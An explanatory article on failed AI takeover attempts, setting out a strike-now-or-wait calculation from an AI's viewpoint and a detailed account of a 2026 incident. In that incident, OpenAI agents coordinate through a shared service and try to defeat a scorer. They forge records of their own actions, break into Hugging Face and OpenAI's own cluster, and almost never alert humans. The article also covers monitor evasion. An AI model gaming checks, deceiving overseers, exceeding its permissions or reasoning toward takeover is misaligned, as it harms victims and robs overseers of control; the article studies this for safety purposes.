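# The aftermath of a failed AI takeover attempt

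## What counts as a failed takeover attempt, and why an AI might strike too early

A failed AI takeover attempt is an event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to seize power that humans could not take back, and fail. AI safety research has mostly studied how to prevent takeover attempts or what would follow a successful one. A failed attempt could still kill people, cut off electricity and wreck computer networks, and governments and companies would have to decide what to do with every other AI system built in the same way. No full attempt has happened. In the closest recorded event, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code.

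### What the terms mean

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce such goals by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

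Researchers also use "misaligned" more loosely than the takeover sense requires. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several meanings, and the one that matters for takeover counts a system as misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user, which makes it misaligned by the safety report's broad definition, but nothing suggests it was working towards an outcome. Words like "goal" and "want" need not imply consciousness. The safety report defines the relevant capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether any AI is conscious.

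A takeover attempt is deliberate action by one or more AI systems to gain power that humans cannot take back. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "AI takeover" to mean the full disempowerment of humanity, and points out that some dangerous behaviour does not aim at it. An AI might escape onto the internet to have more freedom and resources without expecting humans to lose power, which would be alarming but not a takeover attempt.

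A takeover attempt has failed if humans end up back in control with their main institutions working, whatever the damage. Some cases are borderline. An AI that tries to conquer the world but takes only one small country has failed if humans later dislodge it, but has partly succeeded if it stays. If other AI systems, acting on their own account, defeat the attacker, humanity survives, but unless people are in charge afterwards, those systems have taken over instead.

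Loss of control is a related but broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is impossible, humans have no aftermath to manage. A failed attempt is therefore either an "extremely costly" case or one that someone catches before it amounts to loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its planning scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. It proposes response plans for the costly cases and, for the impossible ones, hardening infrastructure in advance so that recovery becomes possible, even if costly. The scheme also separates adversarial loss of control, where an AI works against the people trying to stop it, as in any takeover attempt, from accidental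 loss of control, where for example many automated systems interact too fast for anyone to step in.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) words the test differently, as having "no clear path to regaining control". Whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time, so a situation might qualify in its first week and turn out a month later to have been recoverable.

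Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI could seek power without attempting a takeover, however. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It supports continued monitoring, but warns that regulators who overestimate the danger may neglect harms they can already measure.

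An attempt can fail in four ways, which leave people knowing very different amounts.

People may stop a takeover attempt early. For example, a monitoring system flags an agent while it is copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it) to an outside server, and the company cuts the agent off. Hardly anyone gets hurt, and most people outside the company may not believe the threat was serious.

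People may stop it only after heavy damage, in which case the evidence is hard to dispute and the repair bill is large.

The AI may abandon the attempt partway because it judges that its odds have worsened. If it hides the evidence, nobody learns of the attempt, and the AI stays in use.

An attempt may also fail because the AI makes a mistake. It might knock out a data centre without realising that it is running there, or seize a large amount of computing power, use it to feed itself its own reward signal, and then sit idle. Even if such a failure can look comic, human defences did nothing to cause it, and a later system may not repeat the mistake.

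### Strike now or wait

A takeover attempt is premature if the AI makes it while it is still likely to lose. An AI can still have reason to make such an attempt, because it could lose its chance for good by waiting. Companies keep retraining their models and replacing them with better ones. Retraining might change the AI's goals, and replacement would retire it.

The argument fits in one line. Give success a value of 1, and give every other outcome, quiet replacement included, a value of 0. The AI does better by striking now if

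chance of success now > chance of lasting until later × chance of success then.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it strikes today. If it could hold out until it had more access and more copies running, its chance would rise to 40%, but it has only a 10% chance of avoiding replacement for that long. Waiting therefore gives it only a 4% chance overall (0.10 × 0.40), so it strikes now, even though it has a 95% chance of failing. If its chance of avoiding replacement were above 12.5%, it would wait.

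Failure may well be worse for the AI than replacement. A replaced model might be kept in storage, but if a model attacks its makers and loses, they might delete it and purge everything like it. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls an AI's dislike of such outcomes "failure aversion". If success is worth 1, replacement 0 and failure −F, then striking now is worth 0.05 − 0.95F, and waiting is worth 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.60F), or 0.04 − 0.06F. Striking now is better only if F is below about 0.011.

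In this example, a failure penalty of little more than a hundredth of the prize is enough to make the AI wait. An AI that strikes now fails in the open 95 times in 100, while one that waits does so only 6 times in 100, because it usually never gets to try. If the penalty is more than two thirds of the prize, even the later attempt at 40% odds is not worth making.

Being replaced might also be worth something to the AI if its successor shares its goals. If replacement is worth 0.02, waiting is worth 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058, which is more than striking is worth. This assumes that a failed attempt would alert people and spoil the successor's chances. If it would not, the AI has less to lose by trying.

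| Case | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of lasting | 0.050 | 0.040 | Strike |
| 20% chance of lasting | 0.050 | 0.080 | Wait |
| 10% chance of lasting, failure costs 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.039 | Wait |
| 10% chance of lasting, replacement worth 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.058 | Wait |

It is doubtful that a successor would share the AI's goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines AIs with less than about a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control of the future, and argues that two misaligned models are unlikely to want the same thing if training picks their goals more or less at random. If the AI cares only about itself, a successor is no help. Even so, an AI with so little chance of gaining control has options besides attack. It can write insecure code or do poor safety research, which makes the company more vulnerable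 to a later model. It can also make a deal with humans, admitting its misalignment in return for, say, money held in a foundation that serves its interests.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI under control, illustrates the point with a fictional model named CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q wants to dominate the future but knows that it cannot. It commits small acts of sabotage and never attempts a takeover. Nine months after the story opens, the company deploys CoCo-Q's successor, which leads to a takeover that no premature attempt had warned the company about.

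The largest assumption in the formula is that working under human control is worth nothing to the AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) instead assumes that the AI earns a steady reward in every period it keeps running, and that humans may switch it off in any period. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI discounts each later period by a further 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward. Taking over is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so the AI should confront humans whenever it would lose less than about 49 periods of reward by fighting.

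Saklakov, however, assumes that every takeover succeeds. If an attempt can fail and failure leads to shutdown, the model predicts a more cautious AI. Even if the fight itself causes the AI no losses, it needs about a 51% chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile. An attempt with a 5% chance is worth about 5 periods of reward, compared with 50 for continuing to work.

Whether a premature attempt makes sense for an AI therefore depends heavily on what it gets from behaving well, which is mostly guesswork. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* puts the value of a misaligned AI's best peaceful option "very close to zero", expecting almost no overlap between its values and human ones and little success with promises to share. Carlsmith is less sure, and treats the peaceful option as something developers can improve, much as a decent salary gives an employee less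 reason to rob the firm. Carlsmith also notes that the classic arguments about takeover concentrated on an AI so dominant that it need not worry about failing, an assumption that does not hold for premature attempts.

Human caution gives an AI more reason to strike early. People who expect an attack have reason to shut the AI down first, which makes it less likely to survive if it waits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Saklakov proves a version of this, in which no stable peace exists between an AI and a rational human authority if the AI loses nothing by fighting. This is somewhat reassuring for the humans, because an AI that they rush into striking is weaker than it would have been later.

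### The case that an AI would hold back

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has long doubted that anyone will see a failed attempt. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), of which Hubinger was lead author, describes a model that performs well in training only to keep its developers from modifying it. Such a model defects once it believes they will no longer modify it for doing so. Around the time of GPT-3, Hubinger argued in an online exchange with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that a model bent on world takeover can stay quiet until an attempt would work. By default, Hubinger expected deceptive models to give no warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could show people the larger danger.

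Kokotajlo restated the argument in terms of three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is yet able to take over. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their own readiness before they are able to take over, the first attempt will succeed, because no AI will move until it is ready. This holds even if all three skills improve smoothly. Kokotajlo compared it to a mutiny, in which a sensible crew keeps quiet until it has enough people to win, so the captain finds out too late to stop it.

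A second reason to doubt that a failed attempt will happen is that it requires an AI capable enough to do frightening damage but too weak to win. If that range of capability is narrow, AI may progress through it quickly, and a system within it would probably recognise its position and wait. Hubinger added that advanced AI systems will tend to be alike, since many will be copies or close relatives of a few models. They will therefore defect together or not at all, and a joint defection is less likely to fail.

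This is a strong argument against an attempt by a patient, well-informed AI that expects to be around later, but a much weaker one against other kinds of attempt. In the same exchange, a third researcher put the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at 20%, and the chance of lesser incidents that would still be huge news at 60%.

### Why some might strike anyway

Many models will not have time to wait. Developers may retire a model within months, and the calculation above applies to any model that expects this. Even people who think AIs will mostly wait accept this. In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, one commenter sees a basic difference between AIs that can confidently win and AIs that cannot, but still allows that an AI might try at 10% odds of success, because more powerful AIs are coming and this is its best chance.

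The range may also not be so narrow, because an AI needs far less ability to kill many people or frighten a country than to rule one. Many people in history have been able to kill or frighten on that scale but not to rule. The faster AI improves, the less time it spends in that range, and the stronger Hubinger's argument looks.

An AI might also strike too early because it misjudges its chance of defeating humanity. To estimate that chance, it would have to predict how armies, companies and governments would react to something they have never faced, and it could not rehearse without risking exposure. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system might be superb at breaking into computers and poor at guessing what people will do next. A system with a real chance of winning would probably have to reason well about the world in general, but it is less obvious that it would judge its own prospects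 well, because training may never have tested that skill.

A premature attempt is more likely when many AIs are plotting, because the first to attack will be whichever is most overconfident, however sensible the others are. This is called the Leeroy Jenkins argument, after a player in a video of the online game *World of Warcraft* who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

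A toy simulation illustrates the effect. A thousand hostile AIs each need ten years of preparation to reach good odds of victory. Each makes its own estimate of that time, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack typically comes at a little under four years. With ten AIs, it comes at about seven and a half. With only three, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them attacks too soon.

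A second version releases new models over five years, with each needing less preparation than the last, from ten years down to one, and estimating that time more accurately. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a model that had underestimated the preparation it needed by 7.6 years. The result reverses if the earliest models need a century of preparation and releases are spread over fifty years. Even the overoptimistic estimates of the earliest models are then long enough for competent successors to arrive and attack first. If the earliest models need seventy years instead, the first attack is premature again.

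None of these figures is a forecast, and the simulation assumes that every AI errs independently, which Hubinger would dispute. A million copies of one model share its mistakes, so they count as roughly one plotter. The risk of a premature attempt depends instead on how many really different misaligned models there are, from different developers or different generations. If there are dozens, a premature attempt by at least one looks likely, but if there are only two or three, the case for waiting is much stronger. If misaligned AIs are rare, there will be few attempts of any kind, including premature ones.

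### What agents inside AI companies could do in early 2026

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and private information about how the companies use them. The report centres on "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

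In the formula's terms, those agents could have made an attempt but would almost certainly have lost. They were strong at engineering and, where progress was easy to check, completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. This is evidence against the idea that an AI learns to judge its chances before it becomes dangerous, but it covers only one generation of models, and an AI that is bad at outwitting opponents may not be overconfident.

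The evidence suggests that the agents' motives were limited to the task at hand. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the scheme almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so monitors could read their reasoning in the same way. But METR thought capabilities were advancing so fast that more robust rogue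 deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

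## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

The month METR published its warning, OpenAI's agents were already finding ways around their restrictions. The company was training new research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, so the model repeats whatever earned the reward. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the sandboxes shared access to one internal service, a software library called Artifactory, from which agents could install the programs they needed.

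### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, deliberately left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, which made Artifactory a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read there. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders of OpenAI's security response in early July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

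On 26 June agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

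In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

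Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help as the name of a folder in Artifactory. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Within about four hours, the group had found and confirmed a way to work out the flag for any task in the test.

Those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the next several days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

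The agents divided the work. Some tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, some to learn how the scorer worked or to tamper with it, and others to falsify records of their own actions. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some experiments could ruin the score of the agent that ran them, so organisers recruited agents that had little computing budget left or that had already seen a flag and expected to fail. One recruit still had a large budget and hesitated, but agreed after others pressed it to sacrifice its run for the team.

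Hugging Face was at first a sideline to this research. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. By early 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of its machines.

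At about 01:30 that morning, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Something outside the agents probably shut them down, but the investigators could not find out what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI did not know either, and its agents had meanwhile turned back to its own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that ran the agents' virtual machines. A different unreleased model did some of this, and it found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The activity set off an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI connected the two intrusions. It made its part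 in the incident public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### How the investigators counted

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, reconstructing what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

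The figures come from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol read them all and mark every agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped others do so.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, the researchers drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. On their second visit, this check showed that they had only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a larger set, in which they could identify the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. The check mattered because the investigators pieced together the agents' large joint projects only on the third visit, as Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ajeya Cotra – Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging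 Face* (2026).

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. Every forgery the team found was a small and obvious test, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but printed "SPOOFTEST". The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several known cases and a more ambitious forgery would be harder to find.

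The team's dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol is the main reason for caution. The model had taken part in the attack, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries left out that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but admit that they might not have noticed.

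OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It could remove confidential material from the published text, and it had cut off access to the main model, so nobody could run further tests on it. The agreed review period ended on 13 July, so the inquiry did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

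### Why the agents did it

The agents already had a method for producing the answers, and most of them wanted to know how the scorer would judge it. Many early commentators had assumed that they broke in to steal the answers. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

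| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60 of the 100 cases. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

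Impossible tasks drove most of the activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A person given such a task would eventually report that it was broken, but these agents' training had rewarded persistence and sometimes cheating. OpenAI reviewed one training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for hidden files and test code, and that the training had reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during the run.

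This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI found that the agents' efforts had not improved their scores.

The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused. One saw that agents on the board were taking over Hugging Face's servers and wrote that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, objecting that this would manipulate a person, though it had itself found the credentials that let the agents into Hugging Face.

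These refusals were rare, though OpenAI gives them some prominence as evidence that ethical limits still had some force. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack and still active when it began, more than 90% joined. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that there was nobody to tell, although by then the group had internet access and could have sent an email.

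That result supports one part of Hubinger's argument, that AIs built alike will tend to defect together. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model facing similar tasks, and the few that objected mostly just left. But this model had also received special training in cooperation, so the incident is weaker evidence about how a more varied group of AIs would behave.

### What they damaged

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code storage and staff messaging system. They also downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data, part of which they placed in public datasets. They altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live products. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters.

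Several other organisations suffered lesser intrusions. The agents used a hacked program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack, but they did not break into Modal's own platform. They also stored stolen material on another firm's service through a user's account. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. It shut down the whole family of models behind the attack.

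The break-in did far less harm than a real takeover attempt might do. The agents were looking for information and had no reason to destroy anything. One of them obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials.

### Similar escapes in 2026

OpenAI later acknowledged another episode before the attack, in which agents set up message boards on a German wiki. Neither those agents nor the one that left the first note in May was working on a hacking task. Cotra and her colleagues likewise found that the impossibility of the tasks explained the behaviour better than the subject of the test did.

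Other companies' models have behaved in related ways. Patel mentioned in his interview with Cotra that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was willing to tamper with software that others rely on and to manipulate people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Cotra described a model that accidentally crashed the system supplying its tasks while METR was testing it, then spent hours trying to hack into METR to restart that system. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

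The scale of the Hugging Face break-in was new. In the METR case, a single agent worked for a few hours, while in July hundreds of agents kept joint projects going for days, and some passed on their notes before their runs ended.

### Whether it was a failed takeover attempt

The break-in was not a takeover attempt by the definition used here, because nobody has found that any of the agents sought lasting power. They were trying to pass a test. As far as anyone knows, they set up no rogue deployment and gave very little thought to humans. The transcripts are fairly good evidence of this because, although the agents falsified records of their actions, they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning.

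Cotra nevertheless judged, in a personal essay published the same week as the investigation, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far agents' behaviour had changed, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra was comparing the incident with the typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests for its own code so that they passed. Cotra argued that agents had since moved a long way towards takeover in how many worked together, how long their projects lasted, how far they would sacrifice their own scores for the group, and how much effort they put into covering their tracks.

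Cotra thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. The hidden agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit each new model. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they could gain control of how it built later models. If governments and armies came to depend on those models, the agents could seize power outright. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step by about February 2027. The later steps are much more speculative, and each gives people a chance to notice.

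Several experts saw the incident as an engineering failure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that the models had kept to the goal they were given and merely found an unexpected route to it. The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley argued similarly in Live Science (2026), blaming people who had relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* (2026) called the attack noisy, dependent on old techniques and preventable.

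All three judgements date from July, before the full investigation, and later findings support some better than others. The attack was preventable, since OpenAI found that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about. And they did drift from their assigned goal, since some gave up their own chance of success to help agents with entirely different tasks.

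After the investigators published, the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* (2026) still called the break-in more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. It also objected to accounts that describe agents as excited or self-sacrificing. That objection is fair, but it does not settle whether the agents were dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that playing down the break-in as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point, even if the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to do. Alexander is right under the definition of misaligned AI given earlier, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to hack another company and rejected the result.

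How close the agents came to something worse depends largely on why they ignored humans. Cotra suspects they did so because of what they happened to have read. The paper on ExploitGym described an automated scorer, so they tried to fool one. If it had described human reviewers, they might have tried just as hard to fool people, for example by reading staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The same models can hold subtle conversations about human relationships, so they have the knowledge to try. There is a hint of such deception in the attack itself, where an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, apparently to get it past whoever reviewed it. Cotra's explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess, and outside researchers cannot test it because they have no access to the main model.

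The agents also showed that an AI can badly misjudge its situation. They were skilled enough to break into two companies, yet they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. On 19 July, according to Cotra, they were so conspicuous after gaining control of OpenAI's cluster that the company's security staff caught them quickly. An AI that had those abilities and wanted power might well attempt a takeover too early.

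It is less clear that anyone would have stopped the attack deliberately. Hugging Face expelled the last intruders, but most of the attackers had already stopped for reasons that remain unknown. OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in May and June but made nothing public until its agents had broken into another company. In *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the attack on Hugging Face fortunate because, he argues, nobody outside OpenAI would have learned of its internal failures without an outside victim.

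## How much damage a failed attempt could do

A takeover attempt could do far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in and still fail. Failure rules out extinction, but human institutions can survive an enormous number of deaths. The World Health Organization's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) links COVID-19 to about 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, and governments kept working throughout.

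### What limits the damage

The longer an AI acts before anyone notices, the more harm it can do, especially if it releases something that copies itself. Suppose malware starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every hour. Defenders who stop it after ten hours have about a thousand infected machines to deal with, while those who stop it after twenty have about a million.

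Detection can take months. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack on the US power grid. Hired hackers plant malware in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, where it lies dormant for months. A few power companies notice extra traffic, mistake it for a fault or a supplier's diagnostic connection, and wipe the machines. They do not warn one another because they fear for their reputations. OpenAI's staff likewise saw signs of the message board in May and June 2026 without understanding them.

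A government may learn of the danger even later than the company does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to call in government. The paper recommends hotlines staffed by AI specialists, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies.

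An attacker that reaches many systems may not damage them all. In the Lloyd's scenario, the malware enters more than a hundred sites, but protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it destroys itself, make the attack unworkable in 57% of the control rooms. The hackers damage 50 generators. Differences between systems protect people in this way, and shared software removes some of that protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models or infrastructure. Artifactory, the service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared, was a small example.

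The damage from a failed attempt depends a great deal on whether the harm continues without the AI. The attack on Hugging Face largely ended when most of the agents stopped running. An infectious virus would keep spreading even after people had switched off every computer used to make it.

An AI also has a reason to spare whatever keeps it running. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People still run and repair most of this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as two interacting populations. In this model, an AI population that relies entirely on humans to restore it after failures cannot outlast them, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing while humans decline.

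This restraint is weaker than it looks. A blackout in New York need not affect a data centre on the other side of the country, so an AI can do great regional damage without harming itself. It also works only on an AI that expects to survive. If people are about to shut the AI down for good, it gains nothing by sparing the power grid. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI would not necessarily cause catastrophe even if it were vastly stronger than humanity. The paper's bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI about to be defeated is less powerful, but it has no long-term stake either, unless it expects copies or successors to carry on.

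People's response to the attempt would cause some of the damage. In the Lloyd's scenario, utilities shut down undamaged generators across the region until they know what wrecked the others. About half of the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City stay without power for up to two weeks because the utilities would rather lose sales than risk more generators. Deliberately cutting off networks or power to stop an AI would add to the harm.

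### Why failure does not mean modest harm

An AI might be able to kill millions of people long before it could rule the survivors, because an attack has to work only once. To stay in power, the AI would have to keep finding and defeating resistance, and keep food, electricity and repairs going.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory to a study by the American research organisation RAND, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

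The example shows that an attacker can win with little fighting if people believe resistance is hopeless. But the Dutch had good reason to believe it, because a German army was already in the Netherlands. An AI would find it much harder to convince people that resistance is hopeless while they could still switch off its data centres. If it massacred some people to convince the rest, and they fought on, the takeover would fail despite the deaths.

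An AI might also cause destruction that gains it nothing. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI could threaten destruction to get other things it wants, even if it doesn't hate humans. To make the threat believable, it could set up an attack that goes ahead unless the AI stops it. The attack would then happen if people refused its demands, or if they switched it off without knowing about the arrangement.

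Retaliation might not deter an AI attempting a takeover. Nuclear powers hold back from attacking each other partly because the victim could identify the attacker and strike back. Carlsmith notes that an AI may have no "return address" to strike, and that some weapons that kill humans, such as biological ones, would not harm it.

The formula for deciding whether to strike early or wait has the same implication, because it gives every failure the same value, whether nobody dies or ten million people do. If killing ten million people would raise an AI's chance of success from 5% to 5.1%, an AI that didn't care about human life would kill them. Fear of a harsher punishment might stop it, but people would probably delete it after any serious attempt, however many people it killed.

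Real systems may not be so indifferent to harm. Carlsmith allows that training might remove an AI's willingness to harm people directly but not its inclination to seek power. The agent that spared Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials behaved a little like this. That is mildly encouraging, but one agent's restraint in a hacking test is weak evidence of how a system would act when fighting for its survival.

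### A scale of damage

The table compares five kinds of event. The last column gives a judgement about AI systems acting without human accomplices, using the abilities they have in late 2026.

| Event | Size of the harm | Could an AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of one company | 41 servers entered and a core cluster rebuilt (Hugging Face, 2026) | Yes |
| Worldwide malware outbreak | About $10 billion (NotPetya, 2017) | Probably |
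| Regional blackout lasting weeks | 93 million people without power and $243 billion to $1,024 billion in lost output (Lloyd's scenario) | Possibly |
| Pandemic | 22.1 million excess deaths (COVID-19, WHO) | Probably not |
| Nuclear exchange | Millions to billions of deaths, depending on its size | Very unlikely |

A company breach needs no speculation, because OpenAI's agents carried one out with nobody directing them.

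The same attack suggests that an AI could also cause a malware outbreak, because writing self-spreading malware takes much the same skills as those agents showed. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released, at about $10 billion. An AI's malware could do more damage or less, depending on how many organisations ran the vulnerable software and how quickly they could fix it.

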